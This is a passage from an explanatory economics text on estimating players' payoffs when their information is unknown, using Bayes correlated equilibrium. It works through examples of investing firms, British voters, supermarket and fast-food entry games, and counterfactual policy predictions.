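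With one firm, the analyst can solve the problem by looking at how much investment varies. Its standard deviation would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. Suppose the standard deviation is instead 1, and investment's correlation with demand is 0.6. Demand is then 0.6 units higher, on average, when the firm invests one unit more. For that to justify the extra unit, *s* must be 1/0.6, or 1.67. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the firm knew demand would estimate *s* as 0.6, an error known as attenuation bias. Bergemann and Morris describe *s* as only partially identified even with a single player, but their formula gives exactly 1.67.

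With many firms, the problem returns. Each firm's best response is again *a* = *r*E[*A*] + *s*E[*θ*] + *k*, where *A* is average investment and *θ* is demand. Keep the same standard deviations and the correlation of 0.6, and suppose that any two firms' investments have a correlation of 0.5. The obedience condition derived earlier for producers then becomes

0.6*s* + 0.5*r* = 1, or *s* = (1 − 0.5*r*)/0.6.

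Now *r* and *s* are the unknowns, and one equation can't determine both. (Average investment gives a second equation, but it also contains the unknown *k*.) Here are two explanations that fit the data equally well, with the reports that would produce them:

| | Firms want to match each other | Firms want to offset each other |
|---|---|---|
| Response to others, *r* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Response to demand, *s* | 1.25 | 2.5 |
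| Noise variance of each firm's private report | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noise variance of the public report | 25.8 | 3.0 |

In the first explanation, the public report is almost uninformative, and firms' investments move together largely because firms want to do what others do. In the second, demand matters twice as much to each firm, but firms invest less when they expect others to invest. Their investments still move together because they all read the same fairly informative public report.

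Since *r* is below 1, *s* must be above 0.83, so the analyst can be sure that higher demand makes firms want to invest more. But *r* could be any number below 1, positive or negative, so the data don't show whether firms want to match or offset each other's investment.

### If the analyst knows the information

An analyst who knows how accurate the reports are can recover both numbers. Suppose the noise variances are those in the first column.

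1. Firms differ from the average only because of errors in their private reports. The variance of these differences is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the weight firms put on the private report is √(0.5/1.8), or about 0.53.
2. Average investment varies for reasons other than demand only because of errors in the public report. The variance of this part is 0.5 − 0.6² = 0.14, so the weight on the public report is √(0.14/25.8), or about 0.07.
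3. The private report is about 14 times as precise as the public one. A firm that cared only about demand would give it 14 times the weight, but these firms give it only about 7 times the weight. They rely on the public report twice as much as its precision justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will do.
4. In equilibrium, the ratio of the weights is the ratio of the precisions multiplied by 1 − *r*. So 1 − *r* is a half, *r* is 0.5 and *s* is 1.25.

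With the noise variances in the second column, the same steps give *r* = −1. The method works only if the reports are imperfect. If every firm knew demand exactly, all would invest the same amount, and the analyst could learn only the ratio *s*/(1 − *r*), which is how much investment rises with demand.

Bergemann and Morris relate this to a problem that Charles Manski set out in 1993. Pupils' marks tend to resemble their classmates', perhaps because pupils influence each other, because their classmates' family backgrounds matter, or because they share a teacher. Manski showed that an analyst generally can't separate these effects, but can measure the influence of classmates' marks if the other two effects are absent. The model of investing firms is such a case, and the four steps above extend Manski's positive result to players with imperfect information. However, an analyst who doesn't know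 what information the players have can't determine even the direction of their influence on each other.

Unknown information can make other tests misleading too. In 2012 Áureo de Paula and Xun Tang proposed using correlation between players' actions as evidence that a game has several equilibria. This inference is valid if the players' signals are independent. But in Bergemann and Morris's model, shared information makes actions correlated even though there is only one equilibrium for each information structure.

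### Adding minimum information

Between these extremes, the analyst may be sure that firms' reports meet a minimum quality. In this example, each value of *r* corresponds to one pair of noise variances, and higher values require more accurate private reports and less accurate public ones. A minimum quality for private reports therefore sets a lower limit on *r*, and a minimum quality for public reports sets an upper limit.

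| What firms certainly have | *r* | *s* | *s*/(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | Below 1 | Above 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| A private report, noise variance 2 | 0.29 to 1 | 0.83 to 1.43 | Above 2.0 |
| A public report, noise variance 5 | Below −0.38 | Above 1.98 | 0.83 to 1.44 |
| A private report, noise variance 2, and a public report, noise variance 30 | 0.29 to 0.54 | 1.22 to 1.43 | 2.0 to 2.6 |

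The analyst can conclude that firms want to match each other if they are known to have a private report with a noise variance below about 2.3, and the opposite if they are known to have a public report with a noise variance below about 8.1. No value of *r* fits if firms have both the private report in the second row and the public report in the third, so if the analyst believed they had both, either that belief or the model would be wrong.

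Even a very poor public report helps in the last row, because it excludes explanations in which firms share almost no information. But the analyst still has to be right about the minimum information firms have. If firms want to offset each other and the analyst overestimates their private research, the calculation can give the wrong sign without any indication of the error.

### Voters who may not know their own interests

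In these examples, the analyst could see the state. An experimenter who sets the state can collect such data, but it is often missing outside the laboratory. Suppose the analyst knows only that the single firm invested in 60% of all markets. This fits the earlier figures of 90% in good markets and 30% in bad ones, but it also fits a firm that invests in every good market and 20% of bad ones. The identified set for *x* grows from the range between 1/3 and 7 to all values from 0.2 up.

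In *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha (2023) developed a method for inferring payoffs from choices when information is unknown. Candidate payoffs belong to the identified set if some BCE reproduces the observed frequency of each choice. A linear program can check this condition.

The method needs further assumptions to be useful. Suppose the payoff from each option is a fixed part plus an unobserved taste. Gualdani and Sinha show that the observed choices are consistent with any fixed payoffs if the distribution of tastes is unrestricted, and with any distribution of tastes if the fixed payoffs are unrestricted. This is true even if everyone is fully informed. They therefore assume that tastes have a standard normal distribution, and use how choices vary with observable features.

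They tested the method on simulated people choosing among three options. Each person knew one feature of the options, whose true weight in the payoffs was 1.3, but might not know their own tastes:

| What people know about their tastes | Identified set for the weight | Estimate if the analyst assumes full information |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 to 1.57 | 1.3 |
| Five sixths know everything, the rest nothing | 0 to 1.71 | 1.63 |
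| Nothing | 0 or more | 15.2 |

In the last row, people choose based on the known feature alone. An analyst who thinks people also know their own tastes concludes that the feature must matter enormously to outweigh those tastes.

Gualdani and Sinha then studied the 2017 British general election, using a survey of voters in England. They assumed that people knew how far they stood from each party on four scales from 0 to 10, but might be unsure how much they would like its candidates and its policies on less publicised issues. If people prefer parties close to their own views, each extra point of distance should lower the payoff from voting for a party. The table shows the estimated effect of one point, on a scale where tastes have a standard deviation of 1:

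| Scale | Assuming fully informed voters | With no assumption about what they know of their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| European integration | −0.08 | −0.38 to 0.08 |
| Taxes and social care | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.08 |
| Income inequality | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0 |
| Left to right | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.01 |

Allowing for sampling error makes the ranges wider still. The range for the left-right scale, for example, becomes −3.74 to 0.01 at 95% confidence.

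All four ranges include zero, so Gualdani and Sinha conclude that they can't reject the possibility that distance on these scales was irrelevant to voters. Their assumptions guarantee this result. If nothing observable matters and people know nothing about their tastes, every party and abstention have the same expected payoff, so any pattern of votes is possible. They make this point about the simulations, and it applies equally to the election. The other ends of the ranges are more informative. They show that voters did not prefer parties further from them on inequality, and had at most a slight preference for parties further from them on the left-right scale.

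Gualdani and Sinha also estimated how people would have voted with full information. Abstention would have fallen by 3 to 16 percentage points. The Conservatives and Labour would each have lost at least 12 points, while the Liberal Democrats would have gained at least 12 and the Greens at least 14. They infer that the two big parties benefit from voters' uncertainty.

The model assumes the same distribution of tastes for all five parties, which probably explains much of this result. If only these tastes mattered, 19.4% of fully informed voters would choose each party and 3.1% would abstain. The Greens' predicted share is between 16% and 19%, although under 2% of the sample voted for them. A model that let some parties be more popular than others for unobserved reasons might predict much smaller changes.

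Analysts willing to assume more about information can get a single estimate. In *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025) assume that the researcher can list everything people might use to make their forecasts. They then estimate the payoffs together with the share of people who use each combination of items on the list. They applied this method to car purchases and found that an earlier study had substantially overestimated how much buyers care about fuel costs, because it assumed that buyers predicted those costs perfectly. Most buyers seemed to judge fuel costs by either the car's fuel efficiency or its fuel type, and rarely by both.

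## How have market entry games been estimated this way, and what was found?

Unlike the voters and car buyers in those studies, a firm deciding whether to enter a market has to consider what its rivals will do. Economists usually see only which firms entered, not what each knew about the others.

Suppose two firms face the same decision in many similar markets. A firm earns 0 by staying out, 1 by entering alone and −*d* if both enter. Records show both firms in 10% of the markets, only firm 1 in 40%, only firm 2 in 40% and neither in 10%. Obedience puts two limits on *d*:

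- When firm 1 enters, entering must pay on average, so 0.4 − 0.1*d* ≥ 0 and *d* is at most 4.
- When firm 1 stays out, entering must not pay on average, so 0.1 − 0.4*d* ≤ 0 and *d* is at least 0.25.

Firm 2's conditions are the same, so the identified set runs from 0.25 to 4.

An analyst who assumes Nash equilibrium gets a single value for *d*, even without knowing which equilibrium the firms play in which market. For any positive *d* there are three equilibria. In two of them, one firm enters and the other stays out. In the third, each firm enters with probability 1/(1 + *d*), independently of the other. Only the third can produce markets with both firms or with neither. Markets with both firms are as common as markets with neither, so each firm must enter half the time in that equilibrium, and *d* is 1. The rest of the data fit if the firms play the third equilibrium in 40% of markets and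 each of the other two in 30%.

The two analysts disagree about what the firms may have seen. Under Nash equilibrium, any cue about whose turn it is to enter must be public. The obedience conditions also allow private cues that sometimes conflict. For example, each firm might hear a rumour that a market is "ours" or "theirs", and the two rumours might contradict each other in one market out of five. A firm that enters after hearing "ours" then finds its rival there 20% of the time, and just breaks even if *d* is 4. If *d* is 0.25, a firm that hears "theirs" would just break even by entering. The same rumours are consistent with every value of *d* between 0.25 and 4.

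The weaker assumption therefore gives a sixteenfold range instead of a single number. But if *d* were really 3 and the firms relied on such rumours, an analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium would estimate it as 1, and would be more confident in that wrong estimate the more markets there were.

The costs that obedience allows also depend on how often each outcome occurs. If each of the four outcomes occurred in a quarter of the markets, obedience would again imply a cost of exactly 1. If both firms entered in only 1% of markets and neither entered in another 1%, it would allow any cost from about 0.02 to 49. That cost is therefore hard to estimate when the firms rarely enter the same market.

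### Mistakes that look like mild competition

Real firms also differ in ways the analyst can't see. A local authority might, for instance, require one supermarket chain to build a road before it can open a store. Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2020), in *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information*, allow for this by writing firm 1's profit from entering as

*x*₁*β*₁ + *Δ*₂*y*₂ + *ε*₁.

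Here *x*₁ stands for features the analyst can observe, such as population, and *β*₁ for their effect on profit. *y*₂ is 1 if firm 2 enters and 0 otherwise, so *Δ*₂ is the effect of firm 2's presence on firm 1. Everything else that affects firm 1's profit goes into *ε*₁, which economists call a shock. The payoff state is the combination of all the firms' shocks. (The *Review of Economic Studies* published Magnolfi and Roncoroni's article in 2023. The figures given here are from the earlier working paper.)

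The simplest example has no observable features. Each firm's shock is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and a rival's presence lowers a firm's payoff by 0.5.

- If both firms know both shocks and don't randomise, they both enter only when both shocks exceed 0.5. This happens in 6.25% of markets.
- If each firm knows only its own shock, it enters when that shock exceeds 0.2. Its rival then enters 40% of the time, which costs it 0.2 on average. Both firms enter in 16% of markets.

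Suppose the second case is true, but the analyst assumes the first. Both firms enter 16% of the time, so the analyst infers that each firm's shock exceeds the loss from a rival's presence with probability 0.4, which implies a loss of only 0.2. The firms sometimes enter together by mistake, and the analyst misreads those mistakes as evidence that competition reduces their profits little.

The table shows the estimated cost for each combination of truth and assumption. The true cost is always 0.5.

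| What the analyst assumes | Truth: both firms know both shocks | Truth: one firm knows both | Truth: each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms know both shocks | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| One firm knows both | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Each knows only its own | No value fits | No value fits | 0.50 |
| Each knows at least its own (BCE) | 0.47 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |

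The range in the last row always includes the true value, but its upper limit of 1 is the highest cost that Magnolfi and Roncoroni considered. So in this example the data give only a lower limit on how much competition lowers profits.

The first three rows use only the share of markets that both firms entered. An analyst who used all four frequencies would detect every wrong assumption in this table, because no cost would fit all four. In models with more parameters, a wrong assumption about information can go unnoticed because the estimates of other parameters can compensate for it.

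### From a family of information structures to all of them

*Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* (Grieco, 2014) was the first paper to estimate an entry game without choosing between the two standard assumptions, that firms know all the shocks or that they know only their own. Grieco splits each firm's shock into a public part, which every firm sees, and a private part, which only that firm sees. He estimates the size of each part from the data. Firms know all the shocks if the private part is zero, and only their own if the public part is zero. Grieco applied the model to the entry and exit of grocery stores, and rejected the version in which all the shocks were private.

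An analyst can use this model to estimate how much firms know about each other, which isn't possible with BCE. But the model leaves out many possibilities, such as one firm knowing more about its rival than the rival knows about it, or a firm hearing a rumour about what a rival is planning.

Magnolfi and Roncoroni allow all of these. They assume only that each firm knows at least its own shock, the observable features of the market and the probabilities of its rivals' shocks. Obedience must then hold separately for each value of a firm's own shock. In the example, a firm with a shock of 0.2 is willing to enter only if it thinks its rival's chance of entering is at most 40%, and willing to stay out only if it thinks that chance is at least 40%.

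For some shocks, a firm's other information doesn't affect whether it enters. A firm with a shock above 0.5 enters even if its rival is certain to enter, and a firm with a shock below 0 stays out even if it would be alone. Both firms therefore enter in at least 6.25% and at most 25% of markets, whatever else they know.

As in Gualdani and Sinha's study of voters, possible payoffs for the firms belong to the identified set if, for each kind of market in the data, some BCE reproduces the observed frequencies. As with auctions, the firms' information and equilibrium can differ between markets.

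### Checking one candidate at a time

Magnolfi and Roncoroni can't solve for the identified set directly. They take one candidate set of parameters at a time and measure how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest frequencies that a BCE could produce. Write *P*(*a*) for the observed frequency of the action combination *a*, and *q*(*a*) for its frequency in some BCE. The distance is

max over *b* of min over *q* of Σ *b*(*a*) × [*P*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)],

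where the weights *b*(*a*) can be any numbers whose squares add up to at most one. If the distance is zero for every kind of market, the candidate belongs to the identified set.

For a given *b*, finding the best *q* is a linear program. Its dual is a maximisation, so replacing the program with its dual leaves a single maximisation over *b* and the dual variables. The shocks have to take a limited number of values. With three firms and ten shock values for each, there are 1,000 combinations of shocks and eight combinations of actions, so each kind of market needs 8,000 probabilities and 60 obedience inequalities. One evaluation for a game of about this size took less than 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the search has to repeat it for thousands of candidates.

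In a sample, the distance is rarely exactly zero, even for the true parameters. Magnolfi and Roncoroni therefore keep every candidate whose distance is below a cutoff. They set the cutoff by subsampling, using 100 subsets that are each a quarter the size of the data. The resulting confidence set is designed to contain any given member of the identified set with 95% probability in large samples.

Differences between markets narrow the range the most. Suppose some feature affects only firm 2's profit, and in some markets it makes entry unprofitable for firm 2 whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1 faces no competitor there, so the analyst can estimate its parameters other than the effect of firm 2's presence. If the same feature makes firm 2 certain to enter in other markets, comparing the two groups of markets gives that effect. Elie Tamer used this argument in 2003 for firms that know each other's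 payoffs, and Magnolfi and Roncoroni show that it works whatever the firms know.

Real features rarely vary that much, but smaller variation can still narrow the identified set considerably. In one simulation, the true effect of a rival was −1 and each firm had its own feature that could be −1, 0 or 1. The identified set for the effect ran from −2.19 to −0.82. When the features could be −3, 0 or 3, it shrank to between −1.06 and −0.88.

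The correlation between firms' shocks is harder to determine, because shared information can also make firms act alike. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.8, the identified set ran from 0.12 to 0.8.

### Supermarkets and shopping malls in Italy

Italian shopkeepers complain that large malls drive out local supermarkets. Others argue that malls attract shoppers who also use nearby stores. Magnolfi and Roncoroni tested these claims with data on supermarkets of at least 1,500 square metres in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013. They divided the area into 484 local markets, leaving out the largest cities. Of these markets, 63 had a mall with at least 50 shops, including a grocery store.

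They treated the industry as three players: the cooperatives (Coop Italia and Conad), the Italian independent groups such as Esselunga, and the French chains Auchan and Carrefour. In each market, a player either has at least one large supermarket or has none. Its profit depends on the size of the market, whether the market is in the player's home region, whether there is a mall, which rivals are present, and a shock with a standard deviation of 1.

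The table compares 95% ranges under three assumptions about information. Negative numbers mean lower profit.

| | Each player knows at least its own shock (BCE) | All players know all shocks | Each player knows only its own shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on rivals of the cooperatives | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
| Effect on rivals of the Italian groups | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
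| Effect on rivals of the French chains | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |
| Effect of a mall on the cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 | −2.03 to −1.19 |
| Effect of a mall on the Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
| Effect of a mall on the French chains | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 | −1.30 to −0.46 |
| Correlation between players' shocks | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.90 to 0.99 | Assumed to be 0 |

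Under the weakest assumption, each player's presence lowers its rivals' profits by more than one standard deviation of the shock. The losses could be much larger than an analyst would estimate by assuming that players know everything, for the same reason as in the two-firm example. Players who know everything never enter together by mistake, so the analyst has to conclude that rivals in each shared market do little harm or that the location is unusually good for everyone. This probably also explains why the estimated correlation between shocks is so high in the middle column.

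The last column implies that supermarkets gain a great deal from having a French chain nearby, which is hard to believe. But the method behind it also assumes that shocks are independent. If some towns are attractive for reasons the analyst can't see, several players will enter them, and in a model without correlated shocks this will look like evidence that they benefit from each other's presence. So the comparison with this column doesn't isolate the effect of the information assumption.

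An analyst using either standard assumption would conclude that malls harm at least two of the three players. Without those assumptions, the effect on each player could be negative, zero or positive. Magnolfi and Roncoroni infer that supermarkets suffer more from each other than from malls. The separate ranges for these effects point that way, but they overlap, so they don't establish it on their own. At the values that fit best, a mall raises the profits of the cooperatives and the Italian groups, though they warn that these values are no more likely to be true than others in the confidence set.

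In theory, every parameter value that fits when players know everything should also fit under the weaker assumption, so the ranges in the middle column should lie inside those in the first, but several don't. For example, the effect of the cooperatives could be −0.73 in the middle column but no weaker than −1.11 in the first. Sampling error could cause this, or the stricter model could be wrong, with no parameters that fit it exactly. In that case, its estimates need not be close to the truth.

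The ranges are wide partly because the only observable feature specific to one player is whether the market is in its home region. The estimates assume that developers don't choose sites for malls according to how supermarkets are doing there. Magnolfi and Roncoroni defend this assumption by pointing out that malls draw shoppers from up to 30 minutes' drive away and that planning rules leave developers few sites.

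### Rivals who can see each other's stores

In Magnolfi and Roncoroni's model, players choose once, without seeing what the others do, and may regret the result. In practice, a supermarket manager can see which competitors have opened nearby, so a chain that stays for years in a market with a rival has presumably taken the rival's presence into account.

*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) strengthens the obedience condition. In a Bayes stable equilibrium, the mediator publicly announces everyone's action, and no player wants to change their own action after hearing the whole announcement. The inequality is the same as for a BCE with minimum information, except that the sum runs only over the states and the other players' signals. The others' actions are held fixed, so there is a separate inequality for each combination of actions. Summing these inequalities over the others'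 actions gives the ordinary obedience condition, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is a BCE.

Not every BCE is stable. The BCE in which each of two competing firms invests alone in 45% of bad markets isn't, because it holds only if neither firm sees what the other does. In the example at the start of this section, no stable outcome could produce the data. With known payoffs, no market could stay empty, because either firm could enter it and earn 1.

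Koh justifies the concept with an idea that Roy Radner applied to financial markets in 1979. Traders learn from the market price what other traders know, and in equilibrium nobody wants to trade differently after learning this. In Koh's model, firms learn from each other's decisions instead. Koh proves a counterpart of Bergemann and Morris's theorem, showing that the Bayes stable equilibria are exactly the outcomes that such learning could produce under some expansion of the minimum information. Unlike a BCE, a Bayes stable equilibrium may not exist. For example, there is none in a game where one player wants to match the other and the other wants to differ, because one of them always wants to change.

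Stability also makes some information irrelevant. If a rival's shock affects only the rival's profit, a firm needs to know it only to predict whether the rival will enter, so it is of no further use once the firm can see whether the rival has entered. So if each firm knows its own shock, the stable outcomes are the same as if all the firms knew everything and played a Nash equilibrium without randomising.

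### McDonald's and Burger King

Koh applied this to McDonald's and Burger King in about 55,000 urban census tracts in the United States in 2010. Neither chain had a restaurant in 74% of the tracts, only McDonald's did in 15%, only Burger King did in 6%, and both did in 5%. These entry decisions rarely change. Between 1997 and 2019, a tract with a McDonald's had a 95% chance of still having one three years later, compared with 92% for Burger King.

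The observable features included the number of places to eat, income, each chain's distance from its headquarters and whether the chain already had restaurants in neighbouring tracts. Koh reduced each feature to two values, which gave 128 kinds of market, and used a simpler method than subsampling to allow for sampling error. The method starts with a range for the frequency of each outcome in each kind of market, chosen so that there is about a 95% probability that every range contains the true frequency. A candidate set of parameters is kept if it fits at least one set of frequencies inside these ranges, which a linear program can check.

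The results depended heavily on the minimum information. In the table, the shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

| | No minimum information | McDonald's knows its own shock | Both chains know their own shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of Burger King's presence on McDonald's | −1.83 to 1.62 | −0.89 to −0.14 | No value fits |
| Effect of McDonald's presence on Burger King | −1.81 to 1.22 | −1.19 to −0.25 | No value fits |
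| Effect of many other places to eat | −0.31 to 1.87 | 0.82 to 1.21 | No value fits |
| Effect of poor access to healthy food | −0.71 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.54 | No value fits |
| Correlation between the chains' shocks | 0 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.91 | No value fits |

An analyst who assumes no minimum information can't tell whether the chains hurt each other. At the other extreme, no parameters fit the data if both chains are assumed to know their own shocks. Given the equivalence above, this also rules out the model in which fully informed chains play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, one of the most common models in earlier work on entry.

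In the middle column, each chain's presence lowers the other's profit, and both do better where residents live far from a supermarket. Koh supports the assumption behind these results with press reports that McDonald's is unusually good at researching locations and that competitors used to open next door to benefit from its work. This evidence is reasonable but anecdotal, and all the clear findings depend on the assumption.

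Koh notes that the column could also be empty because the form of the profit function or the distribution of the shocks is wrong, so the rejection holds only if both are right. The rejection also does not show that Magnolfi and Roncoroni were wrong to assume that supermarkets know their own shocks, because they used BCE, which imposes weaker restrictions on the data than stability does.

Koh also compared the two concepts directly. For the same minimum information, the volume of the stable set was at most 5% of the volume of the BCE set, where volume is the product of the widths of all the parameter ranges. The difference for each parameter can be much smaller, because with twelve parameters, narrowing every range by 22% reduces the volume to about 5%.

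The approach requires the costs of opening and closing restaurants to be small, and Koh treats them as negligible compared with long-run profits. If they aren't, a chain might stay in a market it regrets entering, or stay out of one it would like to be in. The fact that its decisions have stayed the same would then not show that they are best responses to its rival's.

### Starbucks and Dunkin' over fifteen years

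In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*, Hara, Ito and Koh (2024) model such costs explicitly, combining Koh's earlier work on firms that compete period after period with a similar project by Hara and Ito. Their chains decide every year whether to operate in each market, and consider the effect on future profits. A chain judges a combination of actions *a* by

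*uᵢ*(*a*, *x*, *θ*) + *δ* × Σ *Vᵢ*(*x′*) × *f*(*x′* | *a*, *x*).

The first term is this year's profit, which depends on the publicly known situation *x*, including who is already in the market, and on this year's shocks *θ*. The second term is the value of the future, where *f* gives the probability of each possible situation *x′* next year, *Vᵢ* is what that situation is worth to the chain, and *δ* is the weight the chain gives to next year compared with this one. A Markov correlated equilibrium is a rule that recommends actions based only on current conditions, and that every player is always willing to obey when judging actions by these two terms.

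As in Koh's earlier work, the obedience conditions are not linear, so an average of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. Hara and colleagues therefore have to assume that the same equilibrium produced the data in every market, an assumption that static BCE doesn't require. The conditions become linear if the analyst assumes no minimum information, because the terms for the future then involve only how often each combination of actions occurs, which the analyst can observe directly.

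The width of the identified set can depend on which equilibrium the firms played. In a simulation with two firms, the true profit was 1.2 for a monopolist and −1.2 for a firm with a competitor. Data from one equilibrium gave bounds of 0.93 to 1.83 for the monopolist's profit and −1.87 to −1.01 for the profit of a firm with a competitor. Data from another equilibrium, with the same payoffs and information, gave wider bounds of 0.88 to 2.52 and −3.16 to −0.65.

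The application covers 35,686 areas of the United States from 2003 to 2017. On average, Starbucks was in 15% of them and Dunkin' in 12%. Both chains rarely entered new areas and left even less often. Some places had only one of the two chains anywhere nearby, so that chain could ignore the other. Hara and colleagues used these places to estimate the chain's entry cost and the effects of local conditions without assuming anything about what it knew of its rival. They then used areas open to both chains to estimate how each affects the other.

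| | Standard assumption: each chain knows only its own shock | Each chain knows at least its own shock |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of Dunkin' on Starbucks | −0.001 to 0.024 | −0.056 to 0.096 |
| Effect of Starbucks on Dunkin' | 0.071 to 0.098 | −0.098 to 0.132 |

Under the standard assumption, Dunkin' benefits when a Starbucks is nearby. If the chains may know more about each other, the effect could be positive or negative. The effect is small in both columns, and even the largest value in the table is only about 7% of the standard deviation of the model's shocks, which is about 1.8. Entering a market costs more than 8. High entry costs therefore seem to be a large part of why coffee chains stay where they are. This is a reason for caution about treating the burger chains' steady behaviour as proof that they have no regrets.

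The second column is somewhat less certain than it looks, because its ranges leave out the sampling error from the first step. The two steps also use data from different places, and Dunkin' may operate differently where it has never faced Starbucks. The model assumes that each chain's shock is drawn anew every year, independently of its rival's. If a location is good for coffee shops year after year, for reasons missing from the data, the chains could seem to benefit from each other in either column.

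### Can an analyst test what firms know?

The empty column in Koh's results suggests a way to check assumptions about what players know. If no payoffs can fit the data when players are assumed to have at least a proposed minimum of information, they must know less than that minimum, provided that the rest of the model is right.

The two-firm example with shocks between −1 and 1 shows how this can work. Suppose each firm in fact knows only its own shock. Both enter in 16% of markets and neither does in 36%, so they do the same thing in 52%. If they knew both shocks, they could do the same thing in at most 50% of markets. This is because one shock is positive and the other negative in half of all markets, and there the firm with the negative shock would stay out and the other, knowing this, would enter. The analyst can therefore reject the idea that the firms knew both shocks without knowing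 how much a rival's presence lowers profits, as long as it doesn't raise them.

With real data, the analyst also has to decide whether a gap like that between 52% and 50% could be due to chance. In their 2024 study of airlines, Han, Kaido and Magnolfi provide a formal test that accounts for chance, and use it to examine whether having a hub at an airport gives an airline better information as well as more market power.

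A test of this kind can show that firms know less than the analyst assumed, but never that they know more, because a BCE already allows for any extra information. To narrow the range of estimates without assuming that firms know more, the analyst has to rule out information they couldn't plausibly have. Hara and colleagues expect applied economists to want this, because BCE and its dynamic version allow so many possibilities that the estimates may not be useful. One way to do it is to use the limits on information that Brooks, Du and Haberman studied.

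## Can the approach predict the effects of a change in policy?

Economists often estimate payoffs to predict what would happen under a new tax, subsidy or planning rule. They call such a prediction a counterfactual. The obvious method, adjusting the estimated payoffs for the policy and finding the BCEs of the new game, ignores the evidence in past behaviour about what the players knew. Some of those BCEs would require the players to have quite different information from what they had before.

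Suppose the single firm, which gains 0.55 by investing if demand is good and loses 1 if it is bad, with equal odds, has invested in every good market and in 55% of bad ones. Demand was then good 64.5% of the times it invested, just enough for it to break even. If it had been more confident on some of those occasions, it would have been less confident on others, and would have stayed out. So it must have been 64.5% sure of good demand every time it invested. Demand was always bad when it stayed out, so it must have known demand was bad each of those times.

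Now a subsidy raises the gain in good markets to 0.9. If the firm's information stays the same, its behaviour does too. It still invests when it is 64.5% sure that demand is good, with an expected profit of 0.645 × 0.9 − 0.355 = 0.23, and still stays out when it knows that demand is bad. The subsidy attracts no new investment. But a tax that pushed the gain even slightly below 0.55 would stop the firm investing altogether.

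If information could change, the analyst could say much less. With a gain of 0.9, the firm might invest in anything from 0% to 90% of bad markets. With a gain of 0.4, it might still invest up to 70% of the time.

### Linking the old game to the new one

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, showed how to hold information fixed without knowing what it is. They treat the players as playing the old and new games at once, with the same signals, and receiving the sum of the two payoffs. Actions in one game don't affect payoffs in the other, so the games are connected only by the players' information.

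An outcome of this linked game is a table *ν*(*a*, *â*, *θ*), where *a* stands for the actions in the old game and *â* for those in the new one. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Adding up the entries over the new actions must reproduce the data from the old game.
2. Players must be willing to obey in the old game. For every player *i*, every pair of recommendations *aᵢ* and *âᵢ*, and every alternative *bᵢ*,

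Σ *ν*(*a*, *â*, *θ*) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*)] ≥ 0.
3. The same must hold in the new game, with the new actions and payoffs.

The sums run over the states and the other players' actions in both games, while player *i*'s recommendation in each game stays fixed. A player who would act differently in the new game on two occasions must have had different information on those occasions, and already had it when playing the old game. Obedience must therefore hold separately for each pair of recommendations.

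Bergemann and colleagues proved that these are exactly the tables that equilibrium play can produce when the two games share an information structure. The proof of the converse uses the recommendations as signals, as in the original theorem, but each signal is now a pair of recommendations. If the data impose a linear condition, all the conditions are linear, so two linear programs again give the range of any expected quantity. The method still works if the analyst sees only actions, or only winning bids, but the first condition is then weaker.

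We can check the conditions for the subsidised firm by hand. Let *g* and *b* be the probabilities that the firm invested in the old game but would stay out of the new one, with good and bad demand respectively.

- Obedience in the old game requires 0.55*g* − *b* ≥ 0 for this pair of recommendations, and 0.55 × (0.5 − *g*) − (0.275 − *b*) ≥ 0 for investing in both games.
- The two left-hand sides add up to zero, so both must be zero, and *b* = 0.55*g*.
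- Obedience to "stay out" in the new game requires 0.9*g* − *b* ≤ 0, or 0.35*g* ≤ 0. So *g* and *b* are both zero, and the firm keeps making all its old investments.

The analyst can also assume that players keep their old information but may learn more. Obedience in the old game then holds only on average over the new recommendations, while obedience in the new game still holds for each pair. With a gain of 0.9, the three assumptions give:

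| The firm's information | Investment in good markets | Investment in bad markets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100% | 55% |
| Stays the same or improves | 39% to 100% | 0% to 55% |
| May change in any way | 0% to 100% | 0% to 90% |

The suitable assumption depends on the policy. The subsidy makes better research worth paying for, so the firm's information might well improve. A privacy law could leave a seller knowing less about its customers.

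If the analyst has data from both games, the same conditions can be used to test whether the firm's information changed. If the firm invested in 60% of bad markets after the subsidy, the analyst could conclude that its information had changed, provided that the assumed payoffs were right.

### A worker who is right three times out of four

Behaviour usually reveals less about information than in this example. Bergemann and colleagues consider a worker who decides whether to take a job. Taking it is equally likely to leave the worker 1 better off or 1 worse off than staying out. The worker makes the right choice 75% of the time, whether the job would bring a gain or a loss. They might always have a signal that is 75% accurate, or they might know the answer half the time and guess otherwise.

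These two explanations give the lowest and highest average payoffs the worker could get if the value of the job changed:

| Change in the job's value | Average payoff, information fixed | Average payoff, information free to change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| None | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| +0.25 | 0.375 to 0.438 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
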